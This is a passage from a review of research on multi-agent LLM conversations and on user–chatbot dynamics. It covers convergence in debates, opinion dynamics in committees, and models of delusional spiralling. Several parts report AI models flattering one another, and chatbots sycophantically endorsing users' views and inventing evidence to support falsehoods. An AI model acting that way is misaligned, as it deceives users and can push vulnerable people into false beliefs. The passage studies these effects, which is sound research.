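To find out what the movement meant, Ko and Geiping had another model rate every turn for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. In self-play, Claude Haiku scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, the next highest. Late in a debate about New Year's resolutions, Haiku wrote that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern".

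Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself. Their scores for such commentary averaged 0.15 higher than in self-play, while no other model raised its partners' scores by more than 0.04. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked Gemini whether they had really "stress-tested this consensus". Gemini praised the "critical metacognitive insight" and soon began analysing the conversation too. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini spread flattery to their partners in the same way.

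These comparisons avoid the bias in the pull measure because they don't use a line between noisy points. They don't show whether the partner has changed or is only replying to what it was asked, since answering a question about the conversation requires talking about it.

Ko and Geiping never disturbed a debate to see whether it would return, so they could not tell these two possibilities apart. One could test this by replacing Haiku with a second copy of Gemini after ten turns. If the commentary stopped at once, Haiku had been driving it, whereas if it faded gradually, the rate would give a half-life. However, Haiku's old messages would still be in the context, and in Kaplanski's loops the amount of retained text strongly affected whether a run returned.

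Debaters that became similar in manner did not always agree. After each turn, they rated six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted towards neutral answers whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, even where its replies grew similar to its partner's. In such a debate, the embeddings would show convergence, but a chain like that of Simhi and colleagues would not, because it records only whether two speakers agree.

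Versions of the same model can also affect a conversation partner differently. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) compared four versions of Llama-3.1-8B that shared a pretrained base but had different later training. One version's hedging shifted by 18% depending on which of the other versions had replied first. That shift was larger than the largest gap in hedging between models from different families, so a forecast for one Llama model may not hold for another.

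### Committees

For conversations with more than two speakers, researchers usually borrow models of how opinions spread among people. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted several of these to groups of language models. Copies of one model reached consensus faster and more predictably than a group of five different models, where influence was very unequal.

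A good fit to finished discussions is weak evidence, as Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found when they tested their own model on unseen runs. Three copies of a model had to diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and revise their answers over five rounds, each after reading one other copy's answer. Let $x_i$ be copy $i$'s probabilities for the possible diseases and $x_j$ those of the copy it reads. The update is

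$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) - c\,\bigl(x_i(k)-x_j(k)\bigr) - \beta_i\,\bigl(x_i(k)-b_i\bigr).$$

The second term moves a copy's opinion towards its neighbour's, and the third moves it towards a hidden "anchor" $b_i$, which represents the copy's own settled view. Without the anchor, opinions can only average out within their starting range, yet in 77% of Llama's runs the probability of the correct disease rose clearly above that range.

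Pokharel and Dantu fitted the equation to two runs of each case and used it to predict the changes in a third. The table shows the share of variance explained, where a negative value means the equation predicted the changes less accurately than always predicting the average change would.

| Model | Anchor, runs used for fitting | Anchor, unseen runs | Averaging only, unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|
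| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

All three fits looked good on the runs that produced them, but only Llama's carried over to new runs. Even Llama's anchor may simply be its average answer to the case, because random fluctuation around a fixed average would by itself give about 0.5, as in the restoring-force regressions. That average would still be useful for predicting where a discussion will tend to stay.

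Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, suggest that some discussions may be unpredictable in detail. Their committees of five discussed policy questions with three options each for 20 rounds. They repeated every discussion about 20 times and measured $D(t)$, the average distance between the committees' preferences at round $t$. They used the slope of $\log D(t)$ from round 3 onwards as the rate of divergence. This slope is positive in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow exponentially.

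On one health-policy question, with temperature set to 0, the rate was 0.022 for a committee of five copies of GPT-4.1-mini and 0.095 for a committee of five different models. At these rates, the distance doubles every 31 rounds for the copies and every 7 rounds for the mixed committee. Giving the members roles such as chair raised the rate to 0.054 for the copies but lowered it to 0.052 for the mixed committee.

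A positive slope can arise without chaos. Commercial models vary a little between runs even at temperature 0, and if those variations accumulated as a random walk, $D(t)$ would grow with the square root of time. Fitting the same line to a square-root curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of 0.051, almost exactly the rate for both committees with roles.

Shimao and colleagues also ran committees of Qwen2.5-7B on hardware set up so that repeating a run exactly gave the same result. Rewording the question without changing its meaning still made the discussions diverge and often changed the decision. This rules out random noise as the cause. However, every member received the reworded question again in each round, so the two committees had different inputs throughout and could settle at different levels without amplifying the initial difference. Using the new wording only in the first round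 would test for amplification more cleanly.

Two other results are better evidence that discussion amplifies differences. Members who judged independently were often less sensitive to the wording, and showing them 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 lowered the rate of divergence in all four scenarios tested. Shimao and colleagues say they have not proved chaos in the mathematical sense, although Ko and Geiping cite their work as describing "chaotic regimes".

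Results for pairs may not extend to larger groups. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a bias, and that these effects do not change in proportion to the number of models. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses physics to derive a threshold for how strong the models' tendency to conform must be, relative to the noise, before a shared bias appears.

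### A user and an agreeable chatbot

A user can also be one half of the system. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is unsure about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each side with probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user updates by Bayes' rule.

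With probability $\pi$, the chatbot sycophantically supports whatever the user just said, inventing evidence if it has to. Otherwise it states a true fact chosen at random, and 60% of such facts point to the truth. The user assumes that every reply is a random true fact, so each one multiplies the user's odds by 3/2 in one direction or the other. Starting from even odds, the user becomes 99% sure of a falsehood once the replies pointing to it outnumber those pointing to the truth by 12.

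These settings imply a tipping point. If $q$ is the user's belief in the falsehood, the next reply supports it with probability $\pi q + 0.4(1-\pi)$. This exceeds one half when

$$q > 0.4 + \frac{0.1}{\pi}.$$

Above that level the user tends to become more deluded, and below it the user tends to recover. The system then has two attractors, truth and falsehood, and the tipping point separates their basins. When fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, there is no tipping point and belief always tends towards the truth.

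| Sycophantic replies | Tipping point | Chance of eventually being 99% sure of the falsehood | Tipping point if the chatbot may not invent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0.8% | None |
| 50% | 60% | 31% | 92% |
| 80% | 53% | 44% | 76% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and likewise found that the share of delusional spirals rises to one half. They cite measurements that put $\pi$ at 50 to 70% for leading models. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the spirals but did not end them, because a chatbot can still choose which true facts to mention. The last column shows that the tipping point moves under this restriction but is still present.

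The user in the table is an "ideal Bayesian", as the title puts it, only in the sense of calculating perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate $\pi$. When $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, these users still spiralled more often than with an honest chatbot, but such spirals have to be rare. A standard result about martingales implies that a user with a correct model of the chatbot and even initial odds can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of $\pi$ they consider possible.

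Other models of this kind also have thresholds. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), belief splits into two stable states once the combined strength of the user's liking for flattery and the chatbot's echoing exceeds twice a rate describing the user's prior inclinations. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot grows more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

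Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a coupled model to 390,447 messages from 19 people's real conversations with chatbots. Many of the 19 belonged to a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. In the fitted model, each such message makes later ones more likely, and this effect decays exponentially.

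| Influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots. Over whole conversations, the chatbots' own earlier messages had the largest average influence, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional reply. A model without the chatbots' effect on users fitted the data much worse.

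The half-lives describe carryover in real conversations, which most of the laboratory studies could not do, but they may be too long. The model has a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation or subject, so a run of messages on one delusional theme may look like carryover, as can happen with runs of refusals. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could produce such a pattern. They also fitted and compared their models on the same messages, so it is not yet known whether half-lives estimated from the first part of a person's chat history would predict the rest.
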